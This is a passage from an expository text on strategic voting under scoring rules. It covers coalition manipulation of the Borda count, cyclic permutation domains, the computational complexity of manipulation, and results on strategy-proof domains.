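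Under veto, 30 extra voters are enough to end the immunity. Alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* tie at 430 points and *d* has 400, so *a* wins alphabetically. All 130 *eabcd* voters sincerely put *d* last. If three of them instead put *a*, *b* and *c* last, one each, those alternatives drop to 429 and *e*, the three voters' favourite, wins with 430. The three lost points go to *d*, which reaches only 403. In a complete tie, an alternative that gained these points would overtake *e*.

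Pritchard and Slinko's analysis of veto with three alternatives makes this condition exact for large random electorates. Suppose *a* scores highest, *b* second and *c* lowest. Each voter with the ranking *bac* who vetoes *a* instead of *c* takes a point from *a* and gives one to *c*. These voters can make *b* win if *a* falls below *b* before *c* catches up with *b*, so *a*'s lead over *b* must be smaller than *b*'s lead over *c*.

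### Keeping a third alternative from winning

A large enough total swing guarantees that *x* finishes ahead of *y*, but not that *x* wins. Pritchard and Slinko illustrate this danger with six voters under the Borda rule, whose ballots are *abc*, *abc*, *bac*, *bca*, *cab* and *cba*. Honest voting gives *b* 7 points, *a* 6 and *c* 5. The two *abc* voters want *a* to win, so they both report *acb*. This puts *a* ahead of *b* by 6 to 5, but *c* now wins with 7 points, which is their worst result.

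In the 530-voter electorate, the *deabc* voters have the same swing of 3 between *d* and *e* as the *abcde* voters. Suppose 41 of them report *dabce*, the ballot that worked before. Then *e* falls to 997 points, behind *d* at 1,000. But *a* rises to 1,131 and wins, and these voters like *a* less than *e*. They can't elect *d* however many of them misreport, because they already rank it first. Its score can't rise above 1,000, and the winner must have at least the average score of 1,060.

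The *bcdea* voters can elect *d*, but only with 53 people, carefully split between two ballots. All 53 must put *d* first, which raises it to 1,106 points. Fifteen of them then report *dbcae*, with *e* last, and the other 38 report *dbcea*, with *a* last. That leaves *a* and *e* at 1,105 points each, one short of *d*. If one more of them puts *e* last instead of *a*, then *a*, the last choice of everyone in the group, draws level with *d* and wins the tie alphabetically.

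Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy turn this bookkeeping into a general test of whether a group can make *x* win. Every member puts *x* first and leaves the other places blank for now. A rival's room is the number of points it can still take without catching *x*, and the members must hand out the rest of their points within that room. For every number *j*, the *j* rivals with the least room must together have room for the *j* lowest point values on every member's ballot.

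For the 53 *bcdea* voters, the rivals with the least room are *a*, with room for 16 points, and *e*, with room for 39. The two lowest places on a Borda ballot are worth 1 and 0, so the group must give these two rivals at least 53 points in total, which fits within their combined room of 55. With 52 voters, the group must give them at least 52 points but there is room for only 50, so the plan fails. The test is exact for very large electorates. In small ones it can be slightly too lenient because nobody can cast a fraction of a ballot, and Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give an example with 21 voters in which the group passes the test but can't change the result. Finding suitable ballots also gets harder as alternatives are added.

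### What the manipulators must know

These examples assume that the manipulators know everyone else's ballot. Without that knowledge, a voter who misreports can make her favourite lose. In the five-voter cycle, the *bcdea* voter can elect her second choice by reporting *cbdea*. But if one more voter with the ranking *bcdea* turns up unexpectedly, honest voting would elect *b*, her favourite, with 14 points to 13 for *c*. Because of her misreport, *c* wins instead, by 14 to 13. Berker and colleagues note that a voter may be wrong about the others because their preferences may shift, she may not know who will turn up, and they may be voting strategically themselves.

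Other voters may also respond, though Pritchard and Wilson, like most of this literature, leave such responses out. In the 530-voter electorate, the 130 voters who prefer *e* to *d* can't defend *e*, because they already rank it first and *d* last. They can still stop *d* by ranking *a* first instead. If 75 of them report *aebcd* after the 41 *abcde* voters have switched to *dabce*, *a* wins by 1,124 points to 1,123. This elects the first choice of the 41 voters who started the manipulation, who could not have elected *a* themselves.

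Members of a group must also trust one another. The 41 voters who report *dabce* take points away from *a*, *b* and *c*, all of which they prefer to *d*. They must agree on *d* even though a group of 61 could have elected *b*, and they need a way to find one another and settle on the same ballot. A single voter facing an exact tie doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, but she does need to know that the tie is exact.

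Some of these obstacles disappear once the votes are counted. Durand (2026) points out in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* that manipulability can also be seen as a source of regret for sincere voters, which may undermine trust in the result. If the 530 ballots were published, the *abcde* voters could see that 61 of them could have elected their second choice instead of their last.

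## How do proofs use cyclic permutations to set scores?

Researchers who study manipulation often need an electorate with particular scores, for example one where *a* leads *b* by exactly seven points. They can't set the scores directly, because every ballot gives points to all the alternatives. A convenient starting point is to take one ballot for each cyclic permutation of a ranking, which ties all the alternatives under every positional scoring rule. After a small change to one ballot, only the alternatives whose positions changed leave the tie.

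### Swapping two neighbours

Suppose we want to put *a* ahead of *b* under the Borda count with four alternatives, without affecting *c* or *d*.

1. Take a ranking with *b* directly above *a*, such as *bacd*, and write out its cyclic permutations: *bacd*, *acdb*, *cdba* and *dbac*. Every alternative has 6 points.
2. Choose a ballot on which *b* and *a* hold neighbouring places that earn different points. On *bacd* they earn 3 and 2.
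3. Swap them, so that *bacd* becomes *abcd*. Now *a* has 7 points, *b* has 5, and *c* and *d* still have 6.

Swapping *b* in place *j* with *a* in place *j*+1 gives *a* an extra sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁ points and takes the same number from *b*. This method works for every scoring rule because s₁ exceeds sₘ, so the points must drop between some two neighbouring places, and *b* and *a* hold those places on one of the ballots. Under plurality the swap has to be between the top two places, and under veto between the bottom two.

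Raising *a* without hurting a serious rival requires a dummy alternative, *d*, that loses the points *a* gains. In each block of four ballots, we can swap *d* with the alternative we want to raise. Two blocks that raise *a* and one that raises *b* give *a* 20 points, *b* 19, *c* 18 and *d* 15. With *m* alternatives, each step requires *m* ballots.

Proofs also use cycles to keep a dummy alternative from winning. The ballots *abcd*, *bcad* and *cabd* rotate three alternatives and keep *d* last. Under the Borda count, *a*, *b* and *c* get 6 points each and *d* gets none. Adding enough copies of these ballots keeps *d* from winning and leaves the score differences among *a*, *b* and *c* unchanged.

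### The reversal pair

Under the Borda count, two ballots can have the same effect as the swap, instead of *m*. One voter ranks *a* first, *b* second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the opposite order, then *a*, then *b*. With four alternatives, the ballots are *abcd* and *dcab*, which give *a* 4 points, *b* 2, and *c* and *d* 3 each.

The pair fails under most other rules, as the four-alternative case shows:

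| Rule | Places swapped in the cyclic block | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* after the swap | Scores from the reversal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1 and 2 | 7, 5, 6, 6 | 4, 2, 3, 3 |
| Plurality | 1 and 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2-approval | 2 and 3 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Veto | 3 and 4 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |

With four or more alternatives, the pair works only if first place earns more than second and the scoring vector is symmetric, meaning that the first and last places together earn as much as the second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. The Borda vector and (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) both meet these conditions.

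The two methods also affect majorities differently. Both voters in a reversal pair prefer *a* to *b* but disagree about every other comparison, so the pair increases *a*'s margin over *b* and changes no other margin. McGarvey used such pairs in 1953 to prove that any pattern of majorities can occur. For every two alternatives, he added the pair that favours the intended winner, which takes at most *m*(*m*−1) voters, or 90 for ten alternatives. If majorities are to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the three pairs are *abc* and *cab*, *bca* and *abc*, and *cab* and *bca*. Together these pairs make two copies of the cyclic profile.

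### Turning a puzzle into an election

Setting the alternatives' scores to chosen values matters most in proofs about how hard it is to find a manipulation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that manipulable profiles exist, but in 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that some rules might be safe in practice if finding the right misreport took too much computation. The problem is usually to decide whether a coalition can make its desired alternative *x* win, given the other ballots.

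For one manipulator and any scoring rule, a fast greedy method finds a ballot that makes *x* win, if one exists. She ranks *x* first, then goes down the ballot and gives each place to any remaining rival that can take its points without overtaking *x*. If no remaining rival can take a place, no ballot works, because all the remaining rivals would have to go below it, where there is one place too few.

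Two manipulators can be much harder to coordinate. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the two-manipulator problem under the Borda count is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would give polynomial-time methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

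Their proof translates a number puzzle into an election. In the puzzle, you are given *q* whole numbers that add up to *q*(*q*+1) and must find two orderings of 1 to *q* that add up, position by position, to those numbers. For 3, 4 and 5, the orderings (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) work. Other researchers had already proved this puzzle NP-complete.

The election for this example has six alternatives, *x*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and a dummy *d*. The honest voters give them these Borda scores:

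| | *x* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *e* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 140 | 147 | 146 | 145 | 150 | 112 |
| Room once both manipulators rank *x* first | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 38 |

Both manipulators rank *x* first, which brings it to 150 points. Since *e* has no room for more points, both must rank it last. The remaining places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points on each ballot, or 20 in total. The dummy *d* can take at most 8 of these, so *a*, *b* and *c* must take at least 12, which is exactly their combined room. So *d* must get both 4s, and the manipulators must divide two sets of 3, 2 and 1 so that *a* gets 3 points, *b* gets 4 and *c* gets 5. This is the original puzzle, and its solution gives the ballots *xdbcae* and *xdcabe*. Every alternative except *d* then has 150 points, and *x* wins because the proof breaks ties in favour of the manipulators.

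Reversal pairs produce the honest scores. Each pair raises one alternative by a point and lowers *d* by a point, so this election needs 28 pairs, or 56 voters. Cyclic blocks would need 168 voters. The 56 voters produce no Condorcet cycle, because majorities prefer *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* to *d* and every other comparison is a tie. The manipulators' difficulty here does not depend on cycles in the majority preferences, because only the scores matter to them.

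### Which proofs rely on cycles

Cyclic ballots have only a secondary role in the other hardness proofs for manipulation. In *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently reached the same result with only three honest voters. They place the important alternatives by hand and fill the other places with three groups of dummies, which rotate from ballot to ballot so that no dummy scores enough to win. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) note that their own proof uses more honest voters but only one dummy instead of many.

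Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, had earlier found the first scoring rule for which manipulation by voters of equal weight is NP-complete. They designed the rule for this purpose and called it "weird". Its vector has long runs of equal points, and the proof again needs only two manipulators. Two ballots that rank the important alternatives in nearly opposite orders set the gaps between their scores. A second part of the profile uses cycles, rotating the important alternatives through the top positions and the dummies through the positions below. This keeps the gaps unchanged and lowers the dummies' scores relative to the important alternatives.

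Proofs about the possible winner problem use cycles to set the gaps between scores. The problem is to decide whether *x* wins under some way of completing voters' partial rankings. Manipulation is the special case where some ballots are complete and the others are blank. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (2018) describes building a profile with prescribed scores as a common strategy in hardness proofs for this problem.

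*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer 2014, first presented in 2008) starts from a covering puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some of the sets in a list of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. Each set becomes an incomplete ballot on which *w*, a strong rival of *x*, can drop to a lower place only if the three alternatives that stand for the set's elements move up past it. The scores let *x* win only if *w* drops often enough and no element alternative moves up twice, so the sets whose ballots have *w* in the lower place must form an exact cover.

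To set the scores, the proof first rotates *x*, *w* and the element alternatives through every ballot, which ties them all. It then adds more cycles, each with one altered ballot. On one such ballot, the order *d*, *w*, *x* becomes *x*, *w*, *d*, so *x* gains two places' worth of points, the dummy *d* loses the same amount, and *w* keeps its place. A last set of cycles lowers the dummies' scores. The theorem holds for the Borda count even if each ballot leaves at most four comparisons undecided.

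In *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, Betzler and Dorn (2009) wanted a result for almost all scoring rules, which the reversal pair can't provide. All their hardness proofs use what they call circular blocks, because these can change the gap between *x* and one rival without changing the other gaps. With *m* alternatives and *p* incomplete ballots, at most *m*²(*p*+1) complete ballots set every gap except the dummy's, and further blocks that rank the dummy last set that one.

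The possible winner problem is NP-complete for every scoring rule they considered except plurality and veto, for which it is easy, and (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), which they left open. Baumeister and Rothe (2011) proved in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy of the Possible Winner* that this last case is hard too.

These results don't carry over to manipulation. The possible winner problem is already hard under 2-approval, but Xia and colleagues show that the smallest manipulating coalition is easy to find under every form of *k*-approval. Manipulators can rank the alternatives in any order, so each one can approve *x* and the *k*−1 rivals that can gain the most points without stopping *x* from winning. A voter whose ranking is partly fixed may not be able to do this.

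### Why hard cases have many alternatives

If the number of alternatives *m* is fixed, a computer can try every way for the manipulators to vote. Only the number of manipulators who cast each ranking matters, so ten manipulators can divide themselves among the 6 rankings of three alternatives in 3,003 ways. With four alternatives there are about 93 million ways, and with five about 246 trillion. The number of ways grows very quickly with *m*, but for any fixed *m* it grows only polynomially with the size of the coalition. Dey and Narahari point out that the computationally hard cases must therefore have many alternatives. Betzler and colleagues note that there are better methods for the Borda count than trying every possibility, and that the exponential part of their running time depends only on the number of alternatives.

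The argument assumes that all votes count equally. If voters have different weights, as shareholders do, manipulation is NP-complete under the Borda count and veto with only three alternatives. The difficulty then comes from splitting the weights rather than from ranking the alternatives.

The hard elections are also very unusual. Betzler and colleagues traced their proof back to an older problem about sorting numbers into groups of three with equal sums. A version with thirty numbers between 100 and 200, in ten groups that each add to 400, becomes a Borda election with 44,000 rivals to *x*, not counting dummies. The manipulators must also use up nearly all the rivals' room exactly. If every rival instead has room for at least *m*−2 points, two manipulators can rank *x* first and list the rivals in opposite orders, which gives each rival exactly *m*−2 points.

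NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, which is still unproven. To get sharper lower bounds on running times, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published another refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). Any running-time bound for a voting problem that relied on the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. The NP-hardness results still hold because they never depended on it.

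### How well simple methods do

For the Borda count, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that a simple method needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum. The method adds manipulators one at a time, and each ranks *x* first and then the rivals from lowest current score to highest.

Davies and colleagues give a case where the method does need the extra manipulator. Two honest voters cast *cabd* and *bcad*, so *a* has 3 points, *b* 4, *c* 5 and *d* 0, and the coalition wants *d* to win. The first manipulator reports *dabc*, which ties *a*, *b* and *c* at 5. However the second orders the three rivals, one of them reaches 7 points while *d* has 6, so the method adds a third. But two manipulators are enough if they report *dbac* and *dacb*, because all four alternatives then have 6 points and *d* wins the tie.

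The better methods plan all the ballots together. Davies and colleagues prove that the manipulators can ignore at first who gives which points. They only need to distribute their combined supply of points so that every alternative receives as many place values as there are manipulators. They can then always sort these values into valid ballots with the same totals. Their Largest Fit method gives the largest remaining value to the alternative with the lowest current score. Average Fit divides the room each rival has left by the number of values it has yet to receive, and gives the next value to the rival with the highest result.

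They tested the methods on thousands of random elections with 4 to 128 honest voters. In half of the experiments all rankings were equally likely. In the other half, voters tended to copy earlier ballots, and the second voter had a 50% chance of repeating the first one's ranking. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible coalition:

| Method | Independent voters, 4 alternatives | Independent voters, 128 alternatives | Copying voters, 4 alternatives | Copying voters, 128 alternatives |
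|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in reverse order | 94% | 66% | 93% | 64% |
| Largest Fit | 93% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Average Fit | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99.9% |

Average Fit hardly gets worse as alternatives are added, although the hard cases are those with many alternatives. The figures leave out the few elections where a computer couldn't find the true minimum within an hour, which may include some of the hardest. Results on random elections are also little evidence of how Average Fit performs on elections designed to be difficult.

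*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2013) gives a theoretical reason to expect easy cases when the number of alternatives is fixed and voters choose their rankings independently. Coalitions much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never matter, and much larger ones can almost always elect any alternative. Between these sizes, the chance of success rises smoothly, whereas the hardest cases in other areas of computer science often occur where a probability jumps suddenly. This evidence is suggestive, and it doesn't cover elections where the number of alternatives grows.

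For other scoring rules, Xia and colleagues treat manipulation as a scheduling problem. Each rival is a job whose size is its points lead over *x*. Each place on the ballot is a machine, and places that earn fewer points are faster machines. If manipulators could cast fractions of ballots, solving this problem would quickly give the exact minimum number of manipulators. Rounding to whole ballots adds at most *m*−2 manipulators to that minimum. This error is small with thousands of manipulators and five alternatives, but the guarantee is poor when there are more alternatives than manipulators.

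Their proof that splitting ballots can reduce the number of manipulators needed by as many as *m*−2 gives the manipulators cyclic ballots. With five alternatives, take the scoring vector (59, 59, 59, 58, 0) and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each lead *x* by 15 points. One voter who could split her ballot equally among *xabcd*, *xbcda*, *xcdab* and *xdabc* would close every gap exactly, because each rival would lose a quarter of 59 points and a quarter of 1 point to *x*. With whole ballots, a rival loses at most one point to *x* on any ballot that doesn't rank it last. If only three voters manipulated, at least one rival would never come last and would still lead *x* by at least 12 points, so the coalition needs four voters.

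## What happens when voters may cast only ballots from the cycle?

In the cyclic profiles above, every successful misreport under the Borda count used a ballot from outside the cycle. The *bcdea* voter reported *ebcda*, for example, and the 41 *abcde* voters reported *dabce*. If voters may hold and report only the *m* cyclic permutations of one ranking, the set of permitted rankings, or domain, is called a cyclic permutation domain.

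Restricting voters to ballots from the cycle can make sense. Suppose a team is choosing a weekday for a weekly meeting. Each member receives a report on some weekday and wants to meet as few working days after that as possible. A member whose report arrives on Wednesday ranks the days Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Monday, Tuesday. The organiser only needs to ask each member which day her report arrives, and the five possible answers give the five ballots in the cycle. Each step down a ballot means waiting one more working day, so the Borda count elects the day with the shortest total wait.

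### Why no cycle ballot helps under the Borda count

Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi (2006), in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, proved that no voter can manipulate the Borda count on this domain, whatever the tie-breaking order. The five-voter cycle, where *a* wins the tie, shows why. The *bcdea* voter would prefer any other winner and has four false ballots to choose from:

| Her report | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | Winner |
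|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bcdea* (honest) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | *a* |
| *cdeab* | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | *a* |
| *deabc* | 12 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 | *a* |
| *eabcd* | 13 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 13 | *a* |
| *abcde* | 14 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | *a* |

To raise *e*, she has to raise everything below it on her honest ballot by the same amount, including *a*.

In general, let her honest ranking be *c*₁*c*₂...*c*ₘ, and suppose she reports the permutation that starts with *c*ⱼ. Then *c*ⱼ and everything below it on her honest ballot gain *j*−1 points each, and everything above *c*ⱼ loses *m*−*j*+1 points. There are two cases:

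- If the honest winner is *c*ⱼ or below it, it gains as much as any rival, so it still wins.
- If the honest winner is above *c*ⱼ, it keeps its position relative to the others that lost points. Only *c*ⱼ or an alternative below it can overtake, and she likes all of these less than the honest winner.

Ties don't affect the argument, because alternatives that move together stay tied or apart exactly as before.

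Coalitions can't gain either. Every ballot in this domain that ranks *y* above *x* puts them the same number of places apart. A voter who prefers *y* to *x* therefore already gives *y* the largest lead over *x* that any permitted ballot allows, so her swing is zero. If *x* wins and every member of a coalition prefers *y*, they can't raise *y*'s score relative to *x*'s.

This rules out the switch from *e* to *d* in the earlier 530-voter electorate, whose honest ballots all belong to the cycle. Even by acting together, the 400 voters who prefer *d* to *e* can't elect *d*. Each of them already puts *d* one point ahead of *e*, and the only permitted ballot that changes this gap puts *e* four points ahead.

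### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The equal gaps also make the Borda count satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which it usually violates. The condition requires that the order of *x* and *y* in the result depend only on how each voter ranks *x* against *y*. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking alternatives satisfies this condition together with a few mild requirements if voters may hold any ranking of three or more alternatives.

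Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example in which the Borda count violates that condition. If 45% of the voters hold *acb* and 55% hold *bac*, then *a* finishes above *b*. If the 45% switch to *abc*, *b* finishes above *a*, although nobody has changed her mind about *a* and *b*. The result changes because *a* is two places above *b* in *acb* but only one place above *b* in *abc*.

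On a cyclic permutation domain this can't happen. Let *y* come *d* places after *x* in the cycle, and let *p* be the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y*. Each of these voters puts *x* ahead by *d* points, and each of the others puts *y* ahead by *m*−*d* points. The average lead of *x* over *y* per voter is

*pd* − (1−*p*)(*m*−*d*) = *m* × (*p* − (1 − *d*/*m*)).

So *x* beats *y* exactly when more than 1 − *d*/*m* of the voters prefer it. This is the share who prefer *x* to *y* in a cyclic profile, where all scores are equal. The Borda count therefore compares each majority with the one that a perfectly balanced cycle would produce. In the 530-voter electorate, *e* is above that level against every rival:

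| Rival | Places after *e* in the cycle | Share who prefer *e* | Share *e* must exceed | *e*'s lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 81.1% | 80% | 30 |
| *b* | 2 | 62.3% | 60% | 60 |
| *c* | 3 | 43.4% | 40% | 90 |
| *d* | 4 | 24.5% | 20% | 120 |

Three quarters of the voters prefer *d* to *e*, yet *e* wins under the Borda rule and *d* comes last. On this domain voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but most of them may still prefer another alternative to the Borda winner. With a hundred alternatives, an alternative gets a higher Borda score than the one just after it in the cycle only if more than 99% of the voters prefer it to that one.

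Some authors use the same name for a different condition, which requires that the winner still win after a losing alternative drops out. The Borda count fails this condition even on a cyclic permutation domain. If *a*, the runner-up, withdraws from the 530-voter election, the scores become *b* 960, *c* 830, *d* 700 and *e* 690, so the former winner, *e*, comes last.

### Why plurality is still manipulable

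Plurality can still be manipulated when voters may cast only ballots from the cycle. Only first places count, and every alternative comes first on one of the permitted ballots, so a voter can give her point to any alternative. With the sincere ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab* and alphabetical tie-breaking, *a* wins. If the *bca* voter instead reports *cab*, her second choice *c* wins with two votes.

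The same is true of veto, because every alternative comes last on one cycle ballot. In the 530-voter electorate, the three *eabcd* voters who could elect *e* under veto can still do so by casting the cycle ballots *bcdea*, *cdeab* and *deabc*.

Other scoring rules differ from the Borda count in the gaps between alternatives' scores. Suppose that with three alternatives, first place earns 1 point, second place *s* and last place 0. The ballot *abc* puts *a* ahead of *b* by 1−*s*, and *cab* puts it ahead by *s*. These gaps are equal only if *s* is a half, which is the Borda count. Barbie and colleagues note that, for any number of alternatives, no other scoring rule has equal gaps on a "rich" domain, meaning one where every alternative comes first in at least one ranking.

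### Are there other domains like this?

Barbie and colleagues prove that the cyclic permutation domains are the only rich domains on which the Borda count is non-manipulable under every tie-breaking order. Adding a single ranking can be enough to break the protection. Take the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and let voters also report *acb*:

- If the tie-breaking order places *b* before *a*, consider two *abc* voters and one *bca* voter. Alternatives *a* and *b* tie at 4 points, and *b* wins. If one *abc* voter reports *acb*, *b* drops to 3 and *a* wins.
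- If the order places *a* before *b*, consider three *abc* voters and two *bca* voters. Now *b* wins by 7 points to 6. If one *abc* voter reports *acb*, the two tie at 6 and *a* wins.

All the honest rankings in both examples belong to the cycle. It's enough that a voter may report one that doesn't.

Both conditions in the theorem matter. Without richness, there are larger safe domains. In one type, every voter ranks the same blocks of alternatives in the same order, and voters differ only in how they rotate the alternatives within each block. With five alternatives, voters might rotate *a*, *b* and *c* in the top three places and order *d* and *e* either way below them. This allows six rankings, but *d* and *e* can never win. Barbie and colleagues also show that the domain *abcd*, *dabc*, *dacb* is safe although its gaps are unequal. It is safe because *b* and *c* can't win and the voters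 who disagree about *a* and *d* can't change the gap between those two alternatives.

Other rich domains are also safe if the tie-breaking order can be chosen to suit them. One of their examples has the rankings *abcd*, *badc*, *cdab* and *dcba*, with alphabetical tie-breaking. Earlier, these four ballots produced a tie under every scoring rule but no majority cycle. In that tie, *a* wins, but the *cdab* voter prefers *d*. If she reports *dcba*, *d* gains a point, but so does *b*, her last choice, which wins the new tie. If *d* came before *b* in the tie-breaking order, her misreport would succeed.

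This domain also belongs to a family that Puppe and Tasnádi describe in *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count* (2006). They study Maskin monotonicity, a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness (the absence of any manipulation). Under Maskin monotonicity, a winner must remain a winner if voters change their rankings without moving any new alternative above it. A rule must have this property for anyone to be able to design a game whose equilibria always produce the rule's winners. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy alone.

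The Borda count has this property on what Puppe and Tasnádi call cyclically nested permutation domains, where blocks of alternatives rotate and the alternatives inside each block rotate too. In the four rankings above, the blocks are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. With six alternatives and three blocks of two, the rankings are *abcdef*, *badcfe*, *cdefab*, *dcfeba*, *efabcd* and *febadc*. Puppe and Tasnádi prove that cyclically nested domains are the only ones with the property among domains where every alternative comes first in some ranking and last in some ranking. Ordinary cyclic permutation domains are the simplest cyclically nested domains.

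A nested domain on *m* alternatives, like a Condorcet cycle, has exactly *m* rankings, and each alternative takes each place once. In a profile with one copy of each ranking, all the alternatives therefore tie under every scoring rule, as they do in a cyclic profile.

### Majority rule needs the opposite condition

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, prove that majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, always produces a winner and is strategy-proof, even against coalitions, exactly when the domain contains no Condorcet cycle. A domain contains a Condorcet cycle if three of its rankings order some three alternatives as *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*. The result applies to electorates so large that ties have negligible probability. Single-peaked preferences are one domain without a Condorcet cycle.

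To prove strategy-proofness, suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner and every member of a coalition prefers *y*. The members already count for *y* against *x*, so no misreport can give *y* more votes, and *x* still beats it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the equivalent argument for a single voter on the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. According to *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023), this set is essentially as large as possible for a strategy-proof rule that lets every alternative win and doesn't leave the choice to a voter picked at random.

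With three candidates, the two rules divide the possible domains between them. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, consider domains in which each candidate comes second in at least one permitted ranking. They look for rules that treat voters alike and candidates alike, almost always produce a single winner, never elect a candidate whom everyone likes less than another, and are strategy-proof against coalitions:

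| Permitted rankings | Rules that meet all the conditions |
|---|---|
| *abc*, *bca* and *cab* only | Borda count |
| These three and at least one more | none |
| No Condorcet cycle | majority rule |

*Exploring Weak Strategy-Proofness in Voting Theory* (Carlstein, 2020) proves that the Borda count and majority rule remain the only possibilities even if the rule only has to withstand manipulation by arbitrarily small coalitions. The proof replaces each large misreport with a sequence of small ones and shows that at least one of the small misreports would benefit the voters who make it.

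### When voters can leave the domain

Both results assume that voters can't cast ballots outside the domain. Dasgupta and Maskin find this assumption plausible for a decision about a public good, where each citizen names a spending level, the median level wins and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. Such a ballot can express only single-peaked preferences. They find the assumption unrealistic for a presidential election.

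Majority rule keeps most of its protection against manipulation without the assumption that voters may cast only ballots from a restricted domain. If voters' true rankings come from a domain without cycles but they may report any ranking, a coalition can create a false cycle and leave the election without a Condorcet winner. Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule to these cases by drawing the winner at random from the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. The draw always includes at least one candidate whom some member of the coalition likes less than the candidate who would win under honest voting, so the misreport fails if voters are cautious enough about bad outcomes.

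The Borda count has no comparable protection, even if every true ranking belongs to the cycle. Near a cycle, voters can manipulate it with ballots from outside the cycle, such as *ebcda* and *dabce*, which raise one alternative without raising those that follow it in cyclic order. By contrast, voters can manipulate plurality and veto using only ballots from the cycle.

A cyclic permutation domain contains *m* of the *m*! possible rankings, so its share shrinks quickly as alternatives are added. It contains 3 of 6 rankings with three alternatives, 5 of 120 with five and 10 of 3,628,800 with ten. By comparison, a single-peaked domain on ten alternatives contains 512. If five voters ranked five alternatives at random, the chance that all their rankings came from the same cycle would be 1 in 331,776. Barbie and colleagues conclude that the Borda count fares poorly against strategic voting because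 its safe domains are so few and so small. The meeting organiser can keep ballots inside a safe domain by asking for a day instead of a ranking, but an election that accepts any ranking has no such restriction.

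## When does a cycle guarantee that someone can gain by misreporting?

When voters may report any ranking, there are two arguments that a missing Condorcet winner makes manipulation possible. In the first, a majority can immediately overturn the honest result. In the second, a single voter can gain by misreporting, though sometimes only after some of the other voters' rankings have changed. Both arguments apply even without the exact tie of a cyclic profile, but neither covers every scoring rule.

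### A majority against every winner

Suppose every alternative loses a majority comparison to some other alternative. With an odd number of voters, this happens whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever alternative *w* wins, more than half of the voters prefer some *x* to *w*. If the rule lets any majority that knows the other ballots elect any alternative it chooses, these voters can elect *x*, and all of them gain.

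Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, calls this condition on the rule the informed majority coalition criterion. Green-Armytage and colleagues found it independently and gave it another name.

The argument applies to unbalanced cycles, such as the one in the ten-voter profile with 3 *abc*, 3 *bca*, 3 *cab* and 1 *cba*. The Borda count elects *c* with 11 points, but six voters prefer *b* to *c*. If all six report *bac*, *b* wins with 13 points to 9 for *a* and 8 for *c*. The argument proves that a coalition exists but does not identify the smallest one. Here, two of the *abc* voters can make *b* win by 12 points to 11 by reporting *bac*.

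With an even number of voters, there may be no Condorcet winner only because some comparisons are tied. In the profile *abcd*, *dcba*, *badc* and *cdab*, for example, no majority prefers another alternative to the winner, so the argument doesn't apply.

The argument also applies to profiles that have no cycle but where the rule does not elect the Condorcet winner. So under a rule that meets Durand's criterion, a profile is safe from manipulation by coalitions only if no majority prefers another alternative to the honest winner.

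### Which scoring rules meet the criterion

Plurality meets this condition for any number of voters and alternatives, since everyone in a majority can vote for *x*. The Borda count does too. Durand proves this by pairing each opponent with one member of the majority, who ranks *x* first and the other alternatives in the reverse of the opponent's order. If the opponent's ballot is *abcdx*, the member reports *xdcba*, and the two ballots together give each alternative 4 points. If the opponent ranks *x* higher, *x* does better still. At least one member of the majority is left over and breaks any tie by ranking *x* first.

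The pairing works for any scoring rule with s₁ > s₂ in which

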